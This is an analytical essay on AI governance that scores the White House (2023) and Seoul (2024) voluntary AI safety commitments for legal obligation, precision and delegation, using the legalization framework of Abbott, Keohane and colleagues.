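# Scoring AI safety pledges for obligation, precision and delegation: the White House and Seoul commitments

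## The two pledges and the three dimensions of legalization

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have made public promises to governments about how they will test, secure and release their systems. The Biden White House announced the first major set, the Voluntary AI Commitments, in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced another, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each set has eight numbered commitments, and neither sets a penalty for breaking one.

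Both pledges are usually called "voluntary". The word is accurate, but it covers several different weaknesses. A promise can be weak because the company is free to drop it, because its wording leaves open what would count as keeping it, or because nobody outside the company has authority to check. Scholars of international relations had met the same problem with treaties and declarations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates these weaknesses by describing international agreements in terms of their obligation (how far they bind), precision (how exactly they define what the parties must do) and delegation (how much authority they give to outsiders). "Legalization" is the paper's term for the degree to which an agreement has these properties. The paper is mainly about governments, but its definition covers "states or other actors", so it does not exclude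 companies.

### The White House commitments

The full text of the 2023 pledge is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In it the companies commit to:

1. test models by internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its dangerous abilities and its failures;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
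3. invest in security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop and deploy ways for users to tell that audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
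7. prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Commitments 1 and 2 concern safety, 3 and 4 security, and 5 to 8 trust. Each has a headline followed by a paragraph of detail, and the two are not always equally firm. The headline of commitment 2 has companies "work toward" information sharing, which almost any meeting might satisfy. In the paragraph beneath it, they commit to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, which an outsider could verify. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, encountered this mixture of specific actions and general statements of purpose, and had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before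 grading the companies' conduct.

Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the 21 July fact sheet. In September 2023 the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and changed which models the commitments cover. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The same eight commitments apply to all sixteen companies, though their businesses are quite different. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to guard model weights is a poor fit for a company that mostly does not develop models.

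The pledge is also meant to be temporary. The companies "intend" it to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, and the White House presented it as a first step toward binding rules. But the clause does not specify a jurisdiction, and nobody is assigned to decide when the condition is met. A July 2026 revision left the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI intact, while US federal policy on frontier models still relies on voluntary engagement with developers, according to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. Some American states have passed their own laws, and Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for one of these, California's SB 53. Companies could therefore disagree about whether such laws have already released them from part of the pledge. A later administration rescinded President Biden's October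 2023 executive order on AI but left the commitments standing, as Wang and colleagues note.

### The Seoul commitments

The White House signatories agreed to a list of actions, while the Seoul signatories mostly agreed to write rules for themselves and then follow them. Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The Seoul commitments have eight paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes", and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full.

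Outcome 1, on managing risk, covers paragraphs I to V. The companies will assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable (II), and explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III). They will say what they intend to do if a model reaches or passes a threshold (IV). Paragraph IV also contains the most far-reaching promise in either pledge, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

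Outcome 2, on internal accountability, consists only of paragraph VI, in which the companies commit to assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the earlier paragraphs. Under Outcome 3, on openness to outsiders, they will be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks (VIII).

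Before the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text, the signatories affirm their commitment to implement "current best practices". These are the eight White House commitments, in the same order and nearly the same words. However, the Seoul text keeps only the headlines and narrows some of them. It limits red-teaming to "severe and novel threats" and drops the discussion of societal risks from public reporting. It also omits the forum for shared standards and the detection programme for insider threats, both of which appear in the detail of the White House text, and the clause about the commitments lasting until regulation arrives. The Seoul signatories instead reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes in public.

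The two governments named sixteen organisations at the launch, in a list that AGORA reproduces. Nine had already signed the White House text: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Inflection, Cohere and IBM. The other seven were Mistral AI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further additions on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. These four bring the total to twenty, which matches the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count.

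Nvidia had also signed the White House text, so when it joined the Seoul commitments, the number of companies on both lists rose to ten. The other ten Seoul signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and xAI, took on the White House text's headline commitments without signing that text.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues use "obligation" in a specifically legal sense. An actor is bound when its conduct under a commitment can be scrutinized under the rules and procedures of international law, and often of domestic law too. A state that breaches a treaty incurs legal responsibility and may owe reparation. It can plead recognized defences, but a change of preference is not one. If it breaks a declaration that all sides agreed was non-binding, other states may complain and apply political pressure, but have no legal claim.

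Precision means that rules "unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe". A more precise rule leaves less room for reasonable people to read it differently.

Delegation means that third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes about them and possibly make further rules. These third parties may be courts, arbitrators or administrative bodies.

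A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant ranks high on obligation, precision and delegation. It binds everyone in the country, its requirements are unambiguous, and courts and agencies interpret and enforce it. Most international agreements rank lower on one or more dimensions, and which ones varies between agreements. Abbott and colleagues therefore treat each dimension as a continuum and insist that drafters can in principle combine any level of one with any level of the others, though some combinations are more common in practice. Parts of a single agreement can also differ, so it makes sense to score each commitment in a pledge separately.

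To show the range, they reduce each dimension to high or low, which yields eight combinations:

| Row | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | TRIPs agreement of the World Trade Organization |
| II | High | Low | High | Competition rules of the original European Economic Community |
| III | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the 1992 action plan on sustainable development |
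| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | High Commissioner on National Minorities, an office of Europe's main security organisation |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |

TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, ranks near the top on obligation, precision and delegation. It is a binding treaty with detailed rules, and members can take disputes over them to a panel and then to an appellate tribunal. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is also binding and precise, but its parties delegated no significant authority to implement it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is not legally binding. The participating states signalled this by specifying that it could not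 be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. They also delegated little, but they wrote the commitments carefully enough that a reader can often tell what a government had agreed to do.

The Helsinki Final Act also shows how a table with only two values loses detail. Abbott and colleagues call the Act "moderately precise" in their text, but the table allows only high or low, so they list its precision as high. They order the rows by giving obligation the most weight and precision the least, but warn against taking the order strictly. They say one might reasonably regard Helsinki, in row VII, as more legalized than the High Commissioner, in row VI.

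A pledge that creates no legal duty can only fall in one of the four rows where obligation is low. In two of those rows delegation is "high" only in a reduced sense, because weak legal obligation almost never comes with judicial or quasi-judicial authority. Governments instead delegate administrative or operational tasks to bodies that run programmes or follow up on what governments have agreed. The most delegation a company pledge can realistically involve is therefore an outside body that monitors and reports.

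The dimensions vary independently, but how much a low level on one matters can depend on another. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase whose meaning a century of court decisions has made more specific. When no court or agency has the authority to interpret a vague rule, the actors it is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. The same vague wording is therefore a bigger defect in a company pledge than in a statute.

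### Stringency and compliance

The definition excludes stringency, or how much a rule demands, which is one of two things readers tend to assume it includes. Abbott and colleagues observe that a conference declaration and a binding treaty could have exactly the same content and still differ greatly in legalization. A treaty with an exact numerical limit and a court to enforce it would score high on all three dimensions even if it required nothing that its signatories were not already doing.

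A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one, though precision is easy to mistake for strictness. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. A "drive slowly" sign would slow them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all.

The AI pledges contain similar contrasts. The White House commitment on outside reporting of vulnerabilities is fairly clear, and a company that already pays people to find bugs in its software can meet it fairly cheaply by extending the scheme to its AI systems. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds could force a company to give up its most valuable product. But each company sets its own thresholds, so how demanding the promise is depends on where the company puts them.

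The other exclusion is compliance, or whether anyone does what the rule requires. Abbott and colleagues leave it out because if keeping a rule were part of what made it legalized, it would be impossible to study whether legalization leads people to keep rules. Compliance has to be kept separate for AI companies too. Wang and colleagues graded what the White House signatories did, and their grades can be used to test scores of the text only if the text was scored without looking at conduct.

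A high legalization score does not make a pledge better. In *Legalization and World Politics*, the introduction to the journal issue in which the definition appeared, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues do not treat legalization as a superior kind of institution, and they are as interested in softer forms as in hard law. Parties with different interests may accept a loose arrangement when they would refuse a tighter one. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal.

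### Why score a voluntary pledge

The main reason to score the three dimensions separately is that different weaknesses need different fixes. Wang and colleagues complain that voluntary measures carry no penalties, that the White House wording is often vague, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor implementation. These complaints concern obligation, precision and delegation respectively, though Wang and colleagues do not use those terms. Better drafting would fix the vagueness without providing a monitor, and an outside monitor could do little with a promise so loose that no conduct would clearly break it.

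Governments are still collecting such pledges, and arguments about them still fail to separate these points. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump called "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism but provides for independent audits. On that description, it is weak on obligation but gives outsiders at least some role. In early December several leading developers agreed to ten more principles, which LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as a guide to "responsible development".

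The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came between those two, and ten companies and six countries signed it in November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism could mean that the Call has no legal force, or that nobody has the power to act on what the outside tests find. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk, a gap in the declaration's content that would remain if the same text became a treaty.

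## Dividing the texts into provisions and setting the scales

A pledge's precision score can depend on how its text is divided. The third White House commitment, on protecting model weights, limits access to people whose jobs require it, which is fairly clear, but it also calls for an "appropriately secure environment", which is vague. The two promises might earn a middling score as one provision, but they would earn different scores if separated. A coder (a person or program that assigns scores by following written rules) could therefore raise a pledge's average by splitting up its clear passages and leaving the vague ones whole. To prevent this, the coder has to decide how to divide the text before scoring anything or looking at what companies did.

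### The choice of unit

Each AI pledge gets a single value for legal status. Whether a text creates legal duties depends on what the parties intended, and the evidence for that lies in the context, negotiating history and form of the whole agreement. Nothing in either pledge gives one commitment a different legal status from the next. Abbott and colleagues also mostly score whole documents when they sort treaties and declarations into their table. For wording, precision and delegation, however, a single value would hide the differences between parts of a text. Abbott and colleagues cite a study by John King Gamble that analysed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea part by part.

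At the other extreme, a coder could score every separate duty. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their 30 yes-or-no indicators, each of which they tied to an excerpt from the White House text:

| Commitment | Indicators | What they ask about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | Internal testing; external testing; coverage of the listed risks |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | Sharing with companies; sharing with governments; a forum; whether the forum shares information on risks |
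| 3. Model weights | 3 | Secure storage; insider threat detection; limits on access |
| 4. Outside reporting | 2 | New bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems in existing bug bounty programs |
| 5. Marking AI content | 4 | Audio; visual content; detection tools; work on a shared technical framework |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; adversarial testing |
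| 7. Societal risks | 4 | Trust and safety teams; AI safety research; privacy; children |
| 8. Society's challenges | 3 | Research and development; education and training; public understanding |

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because narrow criteria leave less room for a scorer's judgment. They accept that a binary answer discards information, but point out that anyone can combine many such answers into a more graded score.

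This is a good way to grade conduct, but it has drawbacks for scoring text. Commitment 6 supplies seven of the 30 points and commitment 4 supplies two because the drafters' lists differ in length, not because of how much public reporting matters. Splitting also requires many small decisions about what counts as a duty. The last of the five things listed in commitment 7, working to manage the risks of AI proactively, has no indicator. One indicator comes from a statement in commitment 2 that a forum "can" help companies share information about risks, which describes a possibility. Commitment 1 also promises research on interpretability and disclosure of red-teaming procedures, but none of its three indicators covers either. Each decision is defensible, but another team would probably have arrived at a number other than 30.

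Treating each numbered commitment as one provision avoids most of these decisions, because the drafters already divided the texts. This gives every coder the same list of sixteen provisions, eight from each pledge. Wang and colleagues also report one average per company for each White House commitment, so the scores can later be compared with company conduct without regrouping.

Treating each numbered commitment as one provision also has drawbacks. Some commitments contain several duties of different kinds, so each provision's scores come from its main duty. Some promises have no number. In the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, the promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit comes before paragraph I, so it gets no row of its own, even though it is the only promise in either pledge with a deadline.

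Paragraphs V and VI of the Seoul text should be scored, even though both are promises about keeping the earlier paragraphs. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, went through the text paragraph by paragraph to see which companies already complied, and marked these two "too meta to evaluate". If nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise, the precision score should reflect that.

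### How many duties a sentence contains

Before choosing a main duty, a coder has to work out which duties a provision contains. Researchers at the University of Toronto have faced this problem since 1996, when the G7 Research Group there began annual reports on whether governments keep their summit promises. The current rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026):

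- "And" generally divides a sentence into two commitments, unless the two halves are very similar in substance.
- "Or" does not divide a sentence, because doing either thing is enough.
- A list after "including" does not automatically make each item a separate commitment.
- A coder may divide a statement only once. If it lists both actions and goals, the coder separates the actions and attaches all the goals to each.

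The manual illustrates the third rule with a pledge to tackle all sources of terrorist financing, "including" seven named sources, from extortion to kidnapping for ransom. This counts as one commitment because the listed items are targets rather than separate actions. A list that contains distinct actions may be split under the rule.

The manual's rule about "and" differs from the one in an earlier coding manual by the same research group, Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (2000). The newer manual counts two commitments in a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and the development of alternative sources, one for each method. The earlier manual would count one, because it separates specific measures only when they serve different goals. The newer approach also produces long lists. The Toronto group counted 150 commitments from the 2025 summit at Kananaskis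 and chose 20 of them for assessment. The disagreement matters less for the AI pledges, because splitting them helps to find the main duty but does not change the number of provisions.

The scoring uses the manual's rules for dividing sentences but not its test for what counts as a commitment. Under that test, a statement must be precise enough to measure and must have a verb that binds the members politically. The test suits a group that wants to grade compliance, but this study measures how precise and how binding promises are. Applying the test here would remove the weakest promises before anyone had scored them and make the pledges look stronger than they are.

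The rule about "or" applies straightforwardly to White House commitment 4. The companies commit to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who disclose weaknesses responsibly, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. A company can choose any of these, so the provision contains one duty. Wang and colleagues split it into two indicators. Adobe had chosen one of the listed options, extending an existing program to cover its image generator, Firefly, and received one point out of two. Four other companies also satisfied only one indicator. If any one option earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

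Paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which has three sentences, is harder to divide. In the first, companies will set out explicit processes they intend to follow if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. The second begins "This includes" and describes processes for continuing development and deployment only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. The third is the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigation fails.

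Paragraph IV contains two duties, one to set out processes and one not to develop or deploy a model. The first two sentences form one duty because the second adds content to the processes in the first. The third sentence is a separate duty because it has its own verb, "commit", and concerns a different act. A company could fulfil either duty without the other. The phrase "not to develop or deploy" means that the company must do neither. Under the Toronto rule, when a provision lists alternatives joined by "or", one is enough, so a coder has to check for a "not" before applying the rule.

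### When the heading and the body differ

In White House commitment 2, the heading on information sharing is looser than the promise of a forum in the body. Wang and colleagues drew indicators from both parts. All sixteen companies met the indicator for a forum, but only two met the one for sharing information with governments. A coder who scored the heading would likewise reach a different result from one who scored the body.

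The rule is to score the main duty in the body and note the heading beside it, because in the body of the White House text the companies "commit", "agree" or say what they "will" do, while the headings are instructions without a subject. The main duty is the promise in the body that most directly carries out the heading. In commitment 1, companies first commit to advancing research on red-teaming, but the heading is about doing red-teaming, so the main duty is the next promise, to develop a red-teaming regime.

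Scoring the body rather than the heading makes commitment 2 look firmer, but it does not always favour the companies. The heading of commitment 8 has companies "develop and deploy" AI systems for society's greatest challenges, but in the body they agree only to support research and development of such systems. The heading of commitment 7 gives priority to research on societal risks, including bias, but in the body companies "commit generally" to a list that omits bias. Wang and colleagues took their indicators for commitment 7 from the body. They gave Adobe no point for its research on AI fairness, which is close to what the heading describes, because they did not consider it AI safety research.

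The headings are the only part of the White House commitments taken on by companies that signed only the Seoul commitments.

The Seoul paragraphs have no headings of their own. The lines that introduce the three outcomes describe states of affairs, such as organisations being accountable, and are not scored. The first sentence of each paragraph completes the words "They will", so it supplies the main duty. In paragraph IV, that duty is to set out processes. The promise not to develop or deploy is more demanding, but choosing it as the main duty for that reason would make the scores partly a measure of stringency. It is listed beside the main entry as a second duty and scored separately.

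### The scales

Abbott and colleagues list indicators of high and low legalization without attaching numbers to them, and Wang and colleagues grade conduct, so neither paper supplies a ready-made scale for the text of a company pledge. The following scales are a new application of the three dimensions:

| Score | Wording strength | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Statement of belief | Nobody could determine compliance | None |
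| 1 | Hortatory: the company will try, seek or encourage | Broad discretion | Consultation or a forum |
| 2 | Undertaking with a condition or exception that the company judges for itself | Limited open questions | Monitoring or publication by an outsider |
| 3 | Unconditional undertaking | Determinate | Binding decision by an outsider |

Treaties provide examples of different wording strengths. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives inviolable at all times and in all places, which would score 3. Many arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. An undertaking with an exception that the state itself judges would score 2. Under the International Monetary Fund's charter, members agree to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, which would score 1. A sentence in which companies recognize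 the importance of something would score 0.

A limit that outsiders can check, such as confining a duty to publicly released models, defines what the duty covers and does not lower its score. Clauses that apply to a whole document, such as the Seoul signatories' right to change their approaches, count once, alongside legal status. If that right counted against every paragraph, no Seoul provision could score above 2, and the differences between the paragraphs would be harder to see.

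To score precision, a coder can imagine having the company's complete internal records and ask whether they would show if the company had kept its promise. The score is 3 if they would settle this in every realistic case, and 2 if the answer depends on one or two undefined terms that the coder can point to. It is 1 if the records could show a breach only by a company that had done almost nothing, and 0 if even that company could plausibly say it had complied. The test assumes full access to the records because a promise can be clearly worded even when secrecy makes it hard to check. The delegation score covers whether anyone outside the company is entitled to see the records.

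Delegation requires an outsider with some authority or role. Self-reporting scores 0, however detailed the report, because the company has given nobody else any authority. An industry forum where companies consult each other scores 1. An outside body that monitors companies or publishes findings about them scores 2. Binding arbitration, as in the tribunal that settles claims between the United States and Iran, would score 3.

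Each scale is meant to measure one thing, unlike the Toronto group's measures of ambition. Juricevic's ambition score has a maximum of five and gives points for changing the status quo, naming specific measures, setting a target date, creating a new institution and taking up a new topic. Two commitments can get the same total, one by being precise and the other by being new. The Global Governance Program now prefers a quicker method that treats a commitment as ambitious if its verb is highly binding, so it combines stringency and obligation in a single number. Such a number may be enough to compare summits, but a drafter cannot use it to identify which weakness to fix.

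The scores are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. A 2 for precision is also not equivalent to a 2 for delegation, so adding scores across dimensions would require a weight for each dimension.

### What the shorter scales lose

Abbott and colleagues state that none of their dimensions "can be fully operationalized", or turned completely into something measurable. They are particularly doubtful about precision, because they think different wordings are difficult to compare except roughly. They cite the example of Gamble, who used a four-point scale of "concreteness" without saying what the points meant. Stating a test for each point, as above, answers that complaint, but the tests still depend on judgment, which is the deeper worry.

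"The Concept of Legalization" lists six levels for obligation, five for precision and two separate sets for delegation, with seven levels for settling disputes and eight for making and implementing rules. Shortening these lists to four levels each removes some distinctions that matter for AI companies and some that do not.

The six levels of the obligation scale combine how firmly a text is worded with its legal status. The upper ones include unconditional duties, escape clauses and hortatory language, while the lowest is an explicit statement that the parties do not intend to be legally bound. A voluntary pledge would fall near the bottom however firmly it was worded. Abbott and colleagues recognize the problem when they observe that many UN declarations state seemingly unconditional obligations even though the bodies adopting them have no power to make law. Coding legal status and wording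 strength separately preserves that distinction. It removes the level for treaties that are formally binding but that states expect one another to ignore when circumstances change, but a coder who works only from the text could not identify these anyway.

The four-point precision scale leaves out the separate level for "standards", which have a clear meaning only in a particular situation. Abbott and colleagues contrast a rule against driving faster than 50 miles per hour with a standard against driving recklessly. The scale scores standards at 1, together with broad discretion, because neither pledge has a court to interpret its standards. If an outside auditor later gained authority to interpret a phrase like "appropriately secure", merging them would hide an important difference. Scoring provisions one at a time also misses whether the rules in a set fit together without contradiction,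 which Abbott and colleagues include in precision. The notes on headings recover a little of this information.

The delegation scale loses the most detail at its upper end, where courts open to private parties, courts with limited jurisdiction and binding arbitration all score 3. This hardly matters for voluntary pledges, which are very unlikely to reach that level. The loss is more serious lower down, where confidential monitoring and monitoring with publicity both score 2, though Abbott and colleagues rank the second higher. A government institute that tests a model and reports privately to its developer would get the same score as an auditor that publishes its findings, although only the auditor would give the public information to act on.

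Two of the five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, use a shorter code in a companion article. A capital letter stands for a high level of obligation, precision or delegation, a small letter for a moderate level and a dash for a low one. They code the Soviet-led trade bloc of the Cold War as {o,p,-}, meaning moderate obligation, moderate precision and low delegation. They describe all three levels for delegation, where D means strong judicial or independent administrative power, d means substantial monitoring, information gathering or non-binding arbitration, and a dash means something like a consultative body. They offer the code as an illustration and do not develop formal criteria.

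Abbott and Snidal's D and d correspond closely to 3 and 2 on the delegation scale. Their dash covers both 1 and 0, since they use it for a low level of a property and not for its absence. Two coders would probably agree more often on three levels than on four. But the White House promise to join a forum would get the same dash as a promise that involves no outsider, and the pledges delegate so little that this is one of the few differences to record.

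## Obligation: how firmly a company binds itself

Abbott and colleagues distinguish six levels of obligation, which mix legal status with strength of wording. For each level, from highest to lowest, the table gives one of their examples and the closest match in the AI pledges.

| Level of obligation | Example | Closest match in the AI pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty, with signs that the parties intend to be legally bound | Diplomatic archives are inviolable at all times | "Commit to publish reports" has the wording but not the legal intent |
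| Political treaty with unstated conditions | Treaties that states expect one another to ignore if their interests change | None |
| Reservations, contingent duties and escape clauses | Parties to the UN climate convention act only after considering their own priorities and circumstances | The exception for sensitive information in Seoul paragraph VII |
| Hortatory duty | Parties to the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights "take steps" toward realizing those rights | "Work toward information sharing" |
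| Norms from a body that cannot make law; recommendations and guidelines | The 1992 Rio Declaration; the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies | Both pledges as whole documents |
| Explicit denial of any intent to be legally bound | A 1992 statement of forest principles with "non-legally binding" in its title | The word "voluntary" comes close |

### Legal status

Both pledges score low on legal status. The White House text refers to "binding obligations" as still to be developed, which implies that its own commitments are not yet binding. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, contains the word "voluntary" once, without elaboration.

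Neither text disclaims legal force as bluntly as the title of the forest statement does. Neither had to, because lawyers don't presume that a company's public promise to a government is binding. Abbott and colleagues explain that lawyers do presume this of a significant agreement between states, unless the parties indicate otherwise.

### Why wording matters in a non-binding text

If a company is free to drop any of these promises whenever it likes, it may not matter whether it wrote "will" or "should", and a coder who grades the verbs might only be grading style.

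Abbott and colleagues leave open whether a legally binding form changes what states do, but they think the care states take in framing agreements suggests that states believe it does. They are discussing the choice between binding and non-binding documents, but the AI pledges show signs of similar care over single words. In the White House commitments, companies "commit" to most things but "commit generally" on societal risks. Every numbered Seoul paragraph begins with something the companies "will" do, and in four of the eight the detail that follows is about what "should" happen, a pattern that is unlikely to be accidental.

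Wording also affects what critics can accuse a company of. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, people argued over whether it had broken its word or revised a plan, and quoted earlier versions of its policy to make their case.

The objection is partly right, because a company risks little by using a firm verb in a document that creates no legal duty. A "will" in a company pledge is therefore a weaker commitment than the same word in a treaty. Wording scores are comparable only between documents with the same legal status, which these two pledges have.

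### From "will" to "recognize"

The next table ranks the main verbs in the two pledges and gives each a wording score. The last column shows how the verbs are treated in the Global Governance Program's manual, which sorts verbs in summit documents into those that count as commitments, those that sometimes count and those that do not.

| Words | Where they occur | Score | Toronto manual |
|---|---|---|---|
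| "Will", "commit to" | Most main duties in both pledges | 3 | Count |
| "Agree to", "pledge to" | White House 5 and 8 | 3 | Count |
| "Intend" | White House clause on duration; Seoul IV | 1 | Counts |
| "Should" | Supporting detail in both pledges | 1 | Sometimes counts |
| "Work toward" | Heading of White House 2; Seoul list of best practices | 1 | Defined as active effort |
| "Commit generally to" | White House 7 | 1 | Gives examples only of adverbs that strengthen a verb |
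| "Recognize", "understand", "acknowledge" | Opening sentences of White House 1, 2 and 4 to 7 | 0 | "Recognize the importance" does not count |

A verb in the top two rows scores 3 only if the company has attached no condition that it judges for itself. Based on a dictionary, the manual also suggests that "commit" might be stronger than "agree". The wording scale does not distinguish between them, because a company that does not develop watermarks has failed just as plainly whether it agreed or committed to develop them.

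The larger disagreement with the manual is over "intend", which it treats as a full commitment. A company can truthfully state an intention and later change its mind, so a score of 1 seems more accurate. The manual also counts "seek" as a commitment, and it suggests coding "strive" as strong because the dictionary defines it as trying hard. Abbott and colleagues treat a treaty duty to "seek to promote" stability as hortatory. The wording scale follows them because a company that tries hard and fails has still kept a promise to try.

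"Commit generally to" is the hardest phrase to score. It could mean that the companies usually commit to these things, with exceptions they choose themselves, which would score 2, or that they support them in a general way, which would score 1. The second reading fits better because the sentence mentions no exceptions and the drafters used a plain "commit" elsewhere, but another careful coder might choose 2.

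"Should" appears eight times in the Seoul text and three times in the somewhat longer White House text. A company is the subject of the verb in only one of the eleven cases. Seoul signatories "should still share" with trusted actors the details they cannot publish. The other cases describe properties that risk assessments, thresholds, reports or watermark data should have, except for one that says users should understand a system's limits. The manual advises coders to treat "should" in a summit document as a commitment, but perhaps not when the verb is passive. Two of the Seoul uses are passive, including the one about explaining how the company chose its thresholds.

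None of these eleven uses is in a main duty, so they do not affect the wording scores of the sixteen provisions. Scoring only main duties therefore makes the Seoul text look firmer than it does when read in full. Seoul paragraph II, for example, scores 3 because companies "will" set out thresholds, but they say only that there "should" be an explanation, which an outsider would need in order to challenge a threshold.

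The manual also codes repeated commitments as weak, because members have agreed to nothing new. The Seoul signatories "affirm their commitment" to practices taken from the White House headings. Under that rule, the same sentence would be weak for OpenAI, which had already signed the White House text, and strong for Mistral, which had not. The wording scale leaves out whether a promise requires anything new, because that is a question of stringency.

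### Counting each qualifier once

A phrase such as "as appropriate" makes a promise easier to escape and harder to interpret. A coder who lowered both the wording and precision scores for each such phrase would count it twice, and the two dimensions would seem to move together when they need not.

A qualifier lowers wording strength if it affects whether the duty applies, and precision if it affects what the duty requires. To tell which, a coder can ask whether the company could use the qualifier to excuse itself from the whole main duty. The qualifier lowers wording strength if it could, and precision if the company would still have to do part of the duty.

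"As appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul text and twice in the White House text, but only one of the six uses is in a main duty. Under Seoul paragraph I, companies will assess risks across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company that never thought it appropriate to assess a model during training would still have to assess it before deployment, so the phrase lowers precision and wording strength stays at 3. This result depends on scoring paragraph I as one provision. If assessment during training were a separate provision, the phrase could excuse a company from all of it and would lower wording strength instead.

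In Seoul paragraph VII, companies pledge to be transparent about implementation "except insofar as" this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Withholding everything would stretch the exception, but it could cover any category of information, and the company decides when it applies. Paragraph VII therefore scores 2 for wording. "Disproportionate" is also undefined, but the provision's precision score is not reduced because the exception already lowers its wording score by a point.

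White House commitment 6 has a similar exception for test results that would be irresponsible to disclose, but the exception appears in a later sentence about what the reports "should" include. The main duty, to publish reports on significant new models, has no exception, so it scores 3.

The second duty in Seoul paragraph IV, not to develop or deploy a model at all, is the most demanding promise in either pledge, yet it scores only 2. It applies only "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Conditions that outsiders can check do not lower a duty's score, but this one does because the company sets the thresholds and the preceding sentence makes further development depend on what the companies themselves "assess". The closing definitions add that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but do not specify who would do so.

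Under paragraph VIII, by contrast, companies need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. The paragraph scores 3 because a company that involves no outsiders still has to say so. The main duty in paragraph IV also scores 3, because companies firmly commit to setting out their processes, even though they only "intend" to follow them.

The same test applies to White House commitment 8, in which companies "agree to support" research on society's greatest challenges. A company that did nothing would not meet this commitment, even though the manual lists "support" among its low-binding verbs. The commitment is vague about what counts as support, which lowers only its precision, not its obligation.

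### Expiry and revision

Each pledge also has a clause that affects all its commitments. The White House commitments expire when regulation takes effect, and the Seoul commitments let companies revise their approaches if they publish their reasons.

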